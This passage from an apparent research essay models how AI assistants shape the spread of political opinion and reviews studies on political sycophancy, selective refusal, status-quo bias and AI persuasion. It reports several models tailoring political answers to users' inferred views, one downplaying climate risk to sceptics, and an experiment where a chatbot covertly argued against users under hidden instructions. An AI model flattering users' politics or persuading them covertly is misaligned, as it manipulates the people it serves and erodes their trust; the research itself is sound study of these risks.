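| Legal abortion | 4.8 (strongly conservative) | 8.4 (strongly liberal) |
| Serious, human-caused climate change | 9.98 (strong sceptic) | 10 (accepts the science) |
| Condemnation of Nazism | 10 (sympathiser) | 10 (neutral) |

All six assistants adapted to the user's taste in pizza, so Timoneda infers that their firmness on other subjects is a policy and not an inability to adapt. All six condemned Nazism to sympathisers and neutral users alike. On climate change, four of them gave sceptics and believers practically the same answer. Of the other two, Grok played down the danger when it spoke to sceptics, and Google's Gemma often declined to answer them.

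Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a similar tendency when they told a model about its user. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points on the five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and up to 1.48 for open-weight models. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

A model can react to a user's group without reacting to the user's opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on short news items with evidence for both political sides. They added a profile of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, or both, and scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

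| Model | Difference between right-wing and left-wing profiles | Difference between right-wing and left-wing opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |

Kimi's answers followed the user's profile but leaned slightly away from a stated opinion. In a test that used only stated opinions, it would have appeared resistant to sycophancy. Across the 13 models, those whose answers shifted most in response to profiles tended to shift least in response to stated opinions. The prompts asked for an opinion and gave the user's background as context, which invites tailoring, so the shifts may differ in size in ordinary use.

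When a user's profile and stated opinion conflicted, the assistant's comments sometimes shifted toward the profile. After a user with a conservative profile expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi's comments still moved 6.9 points to the right. An assistant like this would make people's opinions more like those of their own group. Suppose two conservatives have private views of 0.1 and 0.5, and the assistant answers both with the conservative average of 0.3. If they follow it as often as they return to their private views, their leanings become 0.2 and 0.4. They are closer to each other, but their average is still 0.3, no closer to the liberals' average.

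### Mirroring in the model

The effect of mirroring on the spread of opinion follows from one small change to the formula for isolated users. Let s be the degree of mirroring, so that a user with private view qᵢ hears "yes" with probability

pᵢ = (1 − s)p + s qᵢ

With s = 0, everyone gets the same answer. With s = 1, everyone hears their own private view. The user's leaning is then

[a(1 − s)p + (c + as) qᵢ] / (a + c)

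When the assistant mirrors its users, a share s of its influence (a) moves to each user's private view (which has influence c). The spread of leanings is then (c + as)/(a + c) times what it would be without the assistant, so full mirroring (s = 1) leaves the spread unchanged.

The next table applies this to two equal camps with private views of 0.2 and 0.8, whose members follow the assistant as often as they return to their own views (a = c). The third row uses GPT-5.5's abortion scores, divided by ten, as probabilities. This is a simplification, because an answer such as "legal in most cases" is a moderate position, not a random choice between two extreme ones.

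| Assistant | Answers to the two camps | Leanings | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Same answer for everyone | 0.66 and 0.66 | 0.43 and 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Partial mirroring, as by GPT-5.5 on abortion | 0.48 and 0.84 | 0.34 and 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Full mirroring | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Answers more extreme than the users | 0 and 1 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.40 |

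Partial mirroring cancels only 60 percent of the narrowing. GPT-5.5's answers lean toward each camp but are still closer together than the camps' own views, so the assistant continues to draw the camps together. It would drive them apart only if its answers were further apart than its users' views. That can happen, since the few abortion answers that DeepSeek V4 Flash gave to strongly conservative users averaged 0.1 out of 10, leaving those users almost no room to be more opposed.

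### When an assistant declines to take sides

Developers have reasons to prefer that an assistant decline to answer. As Timoneda explains, people can quote a direct answer on abortion as the company's position, and an assistant that agrees with everyone tells different users different things. Declining avoids both problems but makes the assistant less useful.

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, cover politics under the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". Anthropic publishes scores for how even-handedly its own and rival models treat the two political sides, and for how often they refuse. Both companies test for bias with single questions. OpenAI varies the slant of the question, and Anthropic uses matched pairs of requests for opposing positions. Timoneda notes that neither company's document covers how a model should treat a user whose politics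 it has inferred, which is where he found differences.

His test counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing either. By that measure, GPT-5.5 refused only 7 percent of the time on abortion, while the other five assistants refused at least three quarters of the time. Gemma refused every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 refused 92 percent of the time overall, but took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and only 3 percent of those to everyone else. The positions it took were moderate on average.

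An assistant may also refuse too late to stay neutral. DeepSeek and Mistral's model declined about three quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but they had already responded to the user's opinions during the small talk. DeepSeek's last small-talk replies averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals.

In the model, the effect of a refusal depends on how the user interprets it. If the user keeps their old opinion, the assistant has no influence on that occasion, which amounts to a smaller a. If the user concludes that the question is evenly balanced, the refusal works like an answer with p = 0.5, which narrows the spread as much as a one-sided answer would. A policy of neutrality could therefore have no effect on opinion, or it could draw both camps toward the middle. Scripted users can't show which happens.

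Selective refusal also shifts the average opinion, even when no individual answer is partisan. If an assistant gives moderate answers to one camp and refuses to answer the other, it pulls only the first camp toward the middle.

### Do users hear the same information?

An assistant can also make users more alike by giving them the same facts. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 language models about 155 topics, using 200 different prompts for each topic. They split the answers into about 70 million individual claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. If fᵢ is the share of claims in group i, their measure of diversity is

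D = exp(−Σ fᵢ ln fᵢ)

D is the number of equally common claims that would be as diverse as the actual mix. Four claims that each make up a quarter of the total give D = 4. If one of them makes up 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, D is only about 1.2.

The best model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, while the first 40 pages of a Google search scored 3,110, making search at least 18.7 percent more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison and describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7 percent less varied than Google, but GPT-5's score is about 16 percent lower.

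Newer releases were more diverse than older ones in every model family except Qwen, and models that looked up web pages before answering were more diverse than models that relied on their training. But larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. For several countries, what the models wrote about local topics matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language Wikipedia.

The comparison favours search in one respect. Wright and colleagues compare a model's output over 200 prompts with the contents of up to 40 web pages, and hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic. If most people read only the first two results, searching could make their information just as uniform. The study also counts claims, not conclusions. Two users can learn the same facts about nuclear weapons and disagree about whether to keep them. The study therefore supports the claim that assistants give people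 similar material, but not the stronger claim that they give people the same opinion.

### A shared preference for existing policies

Some leanings don't depend on the user's politics. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes experiments by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo. They asked six chatbots about policy trade-offs and presented each policy once as a new proposal and once as already in force. In one example, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1 percent. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but advised against repealing it when it was already in force.

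Across 28,800 answers, the chatbots recommended going ahead with about 70 percent of existing policies and 34 percent of otherwise identical new ones. Only 6.2 percent of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, so switching chatbots would have done little to avoid this pattern. There was no clear sign of it in advice about recipes or home heating.

PsyPost reports that language models advising on moral dilemmas had a stronger bias toward inaction than people do. It also reports that the models' advice changed depending on whether a question was phrased for a "yes" or a "no", a bias people did not show.

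Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because change has downsides of its own. But everyone in a country lives under the same policies, so a chatbot that favours them pushes all its users there in the same direction, whatever their politics. That makes it a better example of a committed source than a chatbot discussing abortion. In a neighbouring country with the opposite policy, the same chatbot would push the other way, so it could make opinions more alike within each country while keeping them different between the two. If a government changed the policy, the chatbot's advice would presumably change too once its information was up to date, so it would remain a committed source for one view only while the policy stayed the same.

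### Do chatbots pull both sides toward the middle?

The most prominent claim that AI assistants make users' views less extreme appeared in the Financial Times in March 2026. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch reports that all the chatbots he tested moved people away from the most extreme positions. Grok moved them toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them toward the centre-left. On average, hardliners on both sides moved toward the centre even when the chatbots knew their politics.

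He did not observe real people, however. The opinions came from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey, as Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes. James Rosen-Birch describes the rest of the method in UnHerd (2026). Language models played the users, half of them with instructions about what to believe, and discussed political subjects with each chatbot. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as

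new opinion = 0.8 × initial opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's response

Rosen-Birch objects that nothing justifies the 20 percent figure. The persuasion study that Burn-Murdoch cites tested chatbots instructed to persuade, and it did not find that everyone moves a fifth of the way toward whatever a chatbot says. He also doubts that a conversation between two language models can stand in for one with a person.

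These objections are serious for the size of the effect, but less so for its direction. Any positive weight moves a user toward the chatbot's response, so a hardliner becomes more moderate whenever that response is more moderate than the hardliner. The 20 percent weight determines only how far the user moves. The analysis can show where chatbots' responses lie, which doesn't depend on the weight. Whether real users move at all is a separate question, and the participants in the debates run by Jiang and colleagues hardly moved.

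Burn-Murdoch says that his result holds after accounting for sycophancy, so Rosen-Birch is not quite fair when he also criticizes him for ignoring it. The result is also consistent with the evidence of mirroring, because an answer can lean toward the user and still be more moderate than the user. For example, GPT-5.5's abortion answers to strong conservatives were more conservative than its answers to anyone else, but at 4.8 out of 10 they were still close to the middle.

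The blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (From Arse to Elbow, 2026) also criticises the scale. Its anonymous writer learned from an exchange with Burn-Murdoch that the survey questions were chosen to separate Democrats from Republicans, and that the far-left end of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position. If so, some of the "extremists" whom the chatbots moderated held mainstream views.

Another question in the blog is why opinion remains split into two camps after the chatbots' influence if they really favour the centre. The split remains because the formula, which is the model for isolated users with a/(a + c) = 0.2, leaves at least 80 percent of the original distance between any two people. Camps at 0.2 and 0.8 that both hear 0.5 move to 0.26 and 0.74, so they are closer together but do not form a single moderate majority.

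Evidence from essays supports a mild softening without relying on simulated users. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by five language models with essays that people had written for New York Times debates. In debates with two clear sides, 63 percent of the models' essays took a strong stance, compared with 76 percent of the human ones. The newspaper had invited its contributors to argue, so they were probably more outspoken than the public. Most of the models' essays were also not neutral, which doesn't fit a source committed to the middle.

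Help with writing may have a different effect from answers to questions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) finds that, after the release of ChatGPT, political comments on social media became more polarised relative to their earlier trend but less emotional. But the paper inferred AI use from changes in language, and comments written with an assistant's help needn't reflect what the assistant would say if asked.

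### Which description fits which question?

The evidence doesn't support one value of p for all topics. The table lists the main kinds of question, the description that best fits each, and the effect on isolated users who follow the assistant to a similar extent.

| Kind of question | What most assistants do | Description in the model | Effect on the spread of leanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by evidence or broad moral agreement | Give nearly everyone the same firm answer | p close to 1 for everyone | Narrows around that answer |
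| Policy trade-offs outside party politics | Favour the policy already in force | The same p for everyone in a country | Narrows within the country |
| Contested, and the assistant takes a position | Lean toward the user, usually without going as far | Partial mirroring | Narrows, but less |
| Contested, and the assistant declines | Set out both sides | Smaller a, or p = 0.5 if users take balance as a verdict | None, or narrows around the middle |
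| Matters of taste | Agree with the user | Close to full mirroring | Little or none |

An assistant therefore acts most like a committed source on questions where most people already agree and there is the least disagreement to remove. Climate change is an important exception, because the scientific evidence is strong but the public remains divided.

An assistant can also mirror users only if they reveal something about themselves. When Timoneda's scripted users asked about abortion without doing so, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 6.8. Everyone who opens a new conversation with the same plain question starts from that default. On an unfamiliar subject, such as a local ballot measure, users may have no opinion to reveal and may not use wording that signals their party, so the assistant has little reason to treat them differently. They also have little private opinion to return to, which makes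 c small and the assistant's answer more important.

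## How often do people ask an assistant about contested questions, and how far do they follow it?

An assistant's answer about a local ballot measure directly influences only the people who ask for it. The calculations so far assumed values for a, the probability of following the assistant, and c, the probability of returning to the private view. Nobody has measured either directly, but surveys, usage records and persuasion experiments give a rough idea of their size.

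It helps to split a into two parts. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. In the voter model, that gives

a = (probability that a user who reconsiders asks the assistant) × (probability that the user then adopts its answer)

If people ask the assistant one time in twenty when they reconsider an opinion, and adopt its answer a fifth of those times, *a* is 0.01. If hardly anyone asks it, *a* is tiny even if the assistant is very persuasive.

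### How many people ask

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to an OpenAI manager cited by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 percent of US adults used chatbots and 24 percent used them daily, based on a February survey of 5,119 adults. Forty-four percent used ChatGPT, 24 percent used Gemini, and 6 percent used Claude.

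Most of this use has little to do with opinions. In the same survey, 42 percent of adults used chatbots to search for information, but only 13 percent to get news. An earlier Pew Research Center survey, reported in *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, found that 9 percent got news from chatbots often or sometimes, 16 percent rarely and 75 percent never. The questions differed between the two surveys, so the results don't show whether getting news from chatbots is becoming more common.

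Counts of chatbot users also miss people who get AI answers elsewhere. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so someone who types a political question into a search engine may consult an assistant without choosing to.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, found that 21 percent of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot before the November 2026 elections. Ten percent had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. Both figures include people who only planned to use AI, so the share who actually did could be lower.

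NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot declined to tell him how to vote but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Other voters told NPR they relied on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage.

### How often a contested question comes up

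Political questions look much rarer in usage records than in the polls. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data Anthropic released on conversations in April and May 2026. Politics and public records made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of these conversations produced an explanation, and only 3 percent ended in advice or a recommendation.

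A broader definition gives a much larger share. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite Anthropic's figure that 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September touched on politics, public policy or social issues. They also report how often particular subjects came up on a chatbot platform they built for their experiment, where they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

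The last column of the table shows what each share would mean for an average user who has ten conversations a week.

| Subject | Where | Share of conversations | One conversation about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, policy or social issues | Claude | 5.75% | 12 days |
| Economic problems | Experimental platform | 1.8% | 6 weeks |
| Elections or voting | Claude | 0.51% | 20 weeks |
| Immigration | Experimental platform | 0.3% | 33 weeks |
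| Abortion | Experimental platform | 0.04% | 5 years |
| Request for a voting recommendation | Claude | 0.01% | 19 years |

A typical user may talk to an assistant about politics every couple of weeks, but about any one contested question only once in several months or years. The frequency that matters in the voter model is the one for a single question, because a user who asks about tariffs doesn't get the assistant's answer on abortion.

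An average hides how much users differ. A few people probably ask about immigration every week, and most never do. Claude's users are a small part of the public, and ChatGPT's may ask about other things. The 0.01 percent figure for voting recommendations seems low given that 10 percent of adults told AP-NORC they would use AI to choose a candidate. Both figures could be right if those people ask once, shortly before they vote, or if they ask for comparisons and make the choice themselves, as Johnson did.

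Free Systems argues that a small share can still matter. Facebook executives used to point out that politics was only about 6 percent of what users saw, which did not settle the debate about social media and democracy. The absolute numbers are large. If each weekly user of ChatGPT had one conversation a week, and the share about elections were the same as for Claude, there would be about six million conversations about elections each week. This total measures how many people an assistant reaches, but its influence on each of them depends on how often that person asks and how long the effect of an answer lasts.

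People rarely ask an assistant about politics, but the timing of their questions can make up for that. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that held them later, and estimated that a primary raised the political share of conversations by about 20 percent. If people ask just before they vote, even an effect that fades in a month can last long enough to influence their votes.

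### When the AI tries to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how far AI models and people with a strong reason to win could shift opinions in conversation. Participants in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

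| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

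The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

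The AI also had an advantage in another experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

As a committed source, though, an assistant competes with a user's friends and the user's own view, not with champion debaters, from whom few people get their opinions. The experiment does make it unlikely that a lack of persuasive skill keeps *a* small.

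Other experiments suggest that some AI models are more persuasive than others. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

People move less on subjects where they have a firm opinion. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes an experiment in which American voters spent about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points toward Trump. These shifts are much smaller than the 13 points for British policies, although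 the conversations were less than half as long. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

An experiment on little-known issues comes closer to the situation of a voter who looks up an unfamiliar ballot measure. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports that researchers asked 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats about four such issues, including covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Participants gave an opinion, discussed the issue with ChatGPT and gave their opinion again.

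Some participants talked to a biased version of the AI. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* explains that the researchers added an instruction to each message, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat", without telling the participants. Talking to a biased version significantly influenced their opinions. The researchers had chosen subjects on which people were unlikely to have strong views, which in the model's terms means a small c. Their result is therefore good evidence that a one-sided assistant can influence such opinions, but poor evidence about its effect on opinions about abortion or gun control.

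### When nobody tells the AI to persuade

Most assistants have no instructions to persuade their users. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested conversations closer to ordinary use. They asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six AI models, which were not instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted about ten minutes. A control group talked about travel.

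About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a 0-to-10 scale, individual opinions changed by an average of 0.94 points on national political issues and 1.30 on rules for AI chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction. They also include the small random differences that appear whenever people answer the same question twice, so they overstate the AI's influence.

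The average opinion on each proposal is more informative, because random differences largely cancel out. Hewitt and colleagues compared these averages with earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens study an issue, question experts and discuss it in small groups. Opinions tended to shift in the same direction after talking to an AI as after deliberation, while the control group showed no such pattern.

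The six models, each from a different company, also had very similar effects, even though participants found some much more accurate and enjoyable than others. They all pushed opinions in the same direction, as the comparison with committed sources requires, but the spread of opinions did not shrink. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, though they did not test it.

Even a plain factual answer can have some influence on a user's opinions. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had asked for persuasive summaries. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the information was accurate and the question neutral. A user can therefore receive an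 assistant's slant without asking for an opinion, so counting only political conversations understates a.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that the conversation took place. Velez and colleagues left that largely to their participants. They recruited registered voters in three states to use a custom chatbot, which could search the web, write code and answer questions much like a commercial one. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered one of three groups for the next eight:

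- For the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody. It did so only where the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
- The control group used the same chatbot without that instruction.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

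| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation moved people about 12 percent of the length of the scale, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain. The covert effect was so small that the data for the question about $1,500 a month are compatible with no effect.

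One reason was that the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of the first group's conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of that group had not encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the platform for everyone. Even then, 40 percent never encountered it.

But the rarity of covert argument explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that covert argument moved the people who received it by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named basic income, while a typical open one contained 212. This agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that a greater volume of argument is more persuasive.

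Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade its users both secretly and effectively. This seems sound for instructions of this kind, but they point out that a company could also train a model to be more persuasive, which they did not test.

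The experiment is less informative about an assistant that people consult because they want an answer. The chatbot inserted a few sentences into conversations about something else, whereas a user who asks whether basic income is a good idea reads a whole answer about it. People who ask may also be less sure of their opinion, and so easier to influence. Velez and colleagues expect the opposite for politics in general, because people who bring it up tend to be the most engaged, and their attitudes are usually the hardest to change. Both could be true, depending on the question, since an engaged voter may ask about immigration to find arguments for their existing view but ask about a county judge because they have no idea how to vote.

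### Why an experimental effect is not a

It is tempting to read the 13-point shift as a = 0.13. There are several problems with doing so.

**The AI argues one side.** Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, and Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against the user's position. An ordinary assistant often leans toward the user's view on contested questions or declines to answer. A chatbot that argues against every user pushes supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so the results cannot show how giving everyone the same answer would affect a population's opinions.

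The open conversations require participants to pay attention, so they measure acceptance among people who have received the message. Getting *a* requires multiplying that acceptance by the chance that people ask at all, which is small for a single contested question.

The control groups talked about travel or other neutral subjects, so the experiments compare persuasion by a chatbot with no persuasion on the question. In ordinary life, someone who didn't ask an assistant might have read an article instead. In the debates run by Jiang and colleagues, reading a short statement had most of the effect of arguing with a chatbot. Switching to an assistant still makes a difference if people's old sources disagreed with each other and the assistant is the same for everybody, but the average opinion may barely move.

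An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that about one person in seven moved a long way. In the voter model, both have the same effect on the average leaning. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48 percent of the people who started out opposed to the policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans. But some of them started close to the midpoint, where a small movement counts as a switch.

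Most of these problems suggest that an assistant influences opinions less in ordinary use than in the experiments. But the experiments cover only a single conversation, so they leave out the effect of asking repeatedly, which would make the influence larger.

### How quickly the effect fades

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, most of them after about ten months. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

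Velez and colleagues measured how much the effect faded over a shorter period. In a separate test before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

If an effect shrinks by the same fraction every week, these figures can be turned into half-lives:

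| Experiment | Effect at first | Effect later | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 after 3 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 after about 10 months | about 16 weeks |

Neither half-life is precise. The margin of error on the 0.101 allows anything from a half-life of about a week to no fading at all. The two results also don't fit a single steady rate. With a half-life of four weeks, less than a hundredth of a point of the British effect would have been left after ten months. Perhaps most of an effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer, but the topics and the people also differed.

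Fading is the closest thing to a measurement of c, because it shows people returning to their earlier opinions, but it probably overstates c. Some of the fading happens because participants copy friends who never took part in the experiment. If everyone consulted the same assistant, their friends' opinions would have shifted too, and those friends would do less to undo its influence.

### What repeated consultation adds up to

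Suppose a user regularly asks an assistant the same question and always gets the same answer. Each consultation closes a fraction k of the gap between the user's current leaning and that answer. By the next consultation, a fraction r of the user's total shift from their original leaning remains.

Let D be the displacement just after a consultation, once it has become steady, as a fraction of the original gap. Before the next consultation, rD is left, so the remaining gap is 1 − rD. The consultation closes a fraction k of it, which brings the user back to D:

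D = rD + k(1 − rD)

Solving for D gives

D = k / [1 − r(1 − k)]

As an illustration, suppose k is 0.1 and the half-life is four weeks. These values are not estimates, because no experiment has measured k for an ordinary assistant and the half-life is uncertain. For someone who asks every week, r is 0.84. The displacement is 0.10 after the first consultation, 0.18 after the second and 0.23 after the third, and it levels off at 0.41. For someone who asks every four weeks, r is 0.5 and the displacement levels off at 0.18.

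How long the effect lasts matters about as much as how large it is at first. For the weekly user, doubling k to 0.2 raises the steady displacement from 0.41 to 0.61, while doubling the half-life to eight weeks raises it to 0.57. An experiment that measures opinions only at the end of a conversation can estimate the initial effect but not how long it lasts.

Between consultations the displacement fades, so its average over time is lower than D. With steady fading, the average is

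D(1 − r) / ln(1/r)

In the model with isolated users, this average corresponds to a/(a + c), the weight of the assistant's answer in a user's leaning. The next table keeps k at 0.1 and uses both half-lives implied by the experiments. Its last row uses the earlier table's average interval between conversations about immigration.

| User asks | Just after asking, 4-week half-life | Average over time, 4-week half-life | Just after asking, 16-week half-life | Average over time, 16-week half-life |
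|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Every 4 weeks | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Every 33 weeks | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The assistant could become a major influence on someone who asks about a contested question every week, even though each answer moves them only a little. If they ask only every eight months, the assistant's answer has a weight of just 2 to 7 percent. If everybody asked that rarely and heard the same answer, the spread of leanings would narrow by the same percentage, which a survey might well miss.

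In practice the effect would probably be even smaller, because a few people ask often and most don't ask at all. Each consultation shifts a person's opinion less than the one before, so conversations concentrated among a few people shift the average opinion less than the same number spread evenly.

The formula also assumes that the tenth consultation closes as large a share of the remaining gap as the first. That may be wrong, because a user who has already heard the assistant's best arguments might ignore them the next time. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as an open question, and the little evidence available doesn't show that the effects accumulate. Velez and colleagues asked their participants about basic income every week and found no clear growth in the effect. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings to bring up basic income received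 2.4 times as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This is a weak test of what happens when people ask for a full answer every week, because the messages were brief asides and even the most exposed third received fewer than two on average.

Repetition and fading matter much less when people have to answer a question only once. Suppose a fifth of voters ask the same assistant about an obscure ballot measure the day before an election, and its answer moves each of them 13 points toward "yes", as open persuasion did in Britain. The result would then move by 2.6 points, enough to decide a close vote. An assistant that wasn't trying to persuade would probably move them less on a familiar policy, though perhaps not on a measure they had never heard of.

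## What changes with several assistants, or with one that learns from its users?

No assistant reaches everyone, and they all change often. With several assistants, their number matters less than whether they disagree and whether people choose the one that shares their politics. An assistant that learns from its users usually stops moving their average opinion, but it can still make their opinions more alike.

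### Two sources that never agree

Bhat and Redner (2019), in *Polarization and Consensus by Opposing External Sources*, added two news sources to a fully connected voter model. One always favours "yes" and the other always favours "no". Each source reaches a share ℓ of the voters. Voters copy one contact at a time as usual, but those whom a source reaches are w times as likely to pick it as any particular fellow voter. The strength of a source is then

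α = wℓ

If a source reaches every voter, and each voter is twice as likely to pick it as to pick any one other voter, its strength is 2. If it reaches only half of the voters, its strength is 1. In a large population, a source of strength α has the same effect as α zealots.

If both sources have a strength below 1, the population spends most of its time close to agreement, sometimes on "yes" and sometimes on "no". If both are above 1, it is usually near an even split. If both are exactly 1, all splits are equally likely, as with one zealot on each side.

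Bhat and Redner's formulas give the following average times for 1,000 voters, converted here to rounds in which each person reconsiders once on average.

| Strength of each source | From an even split to full agreement | From full agreement to an even split |
|---|---|---|
| No sources | 690 rounds | never |
| 0.5 | 1,200 rounds | 1,200 rounds |
| 1 | 3,100 rounds | 690 rounds |
| 2 | 84,000 rounds | 400 rounds |

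Full agreement takes so long with strong sources because the last few dissenters have to disappear while one of the sources keeps creating new ones. That source also makes any full agreement temporary.

The difference between the time to reach agreement and the time to return to an even split widens as the population size N grows. The time to reach agreement grows in proportion to N for strengths below 1, as N ln N at a strength of 1, and as N^α for a strength α above 1. The time to return to an even split grows only in proportion to N, unless the sources are extremely weak. If the sources differ in strength, the weaker one determines how the time to reach agreement grows. In simulations with strengths of 1.5 and 2, that time grew as N^1.5.

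Two opposed assistants of equal popularity would each have a strength far above 1. If users follow one or the other in 1 percent of their reconsiderations and otherwise copy peers, each assistant has the same effect as about five zealots among 1,000 users, or about 5,000 among a million. The larger population would stay within about one percentage point of an even split nearly all the time.

A population can be evenly split without containing two camps, although Bhat and Redner call an even split "politically polarized". If everyone hears both sources equally, everyone has a leaning of 0.5 and the spread of leanings is zero.

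The researchers also studied a population of two groups with few links between them, where each news source reaches only one group. Each group tends to agree with its own source, so the population spends much of its time with the groups unanimous on opposite sides. Stronger sources and fewer links between the groups make this division last longer. The same two sources can therefore produce either a mixed population or two opposed camps, depending on whom each source reaches.

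### Choosing at random or by politics

The same contrast appears among users who never talk to each other. Suppose users pick an assistant at random for each question, and 60 percent of questions go to an assistant with p = 0.9 and 40 percent to one with p = 0.4. Users then hear "yes" with probability 0.7, so the two assistants have the same effect on leanings as a single one with p = 0.7.

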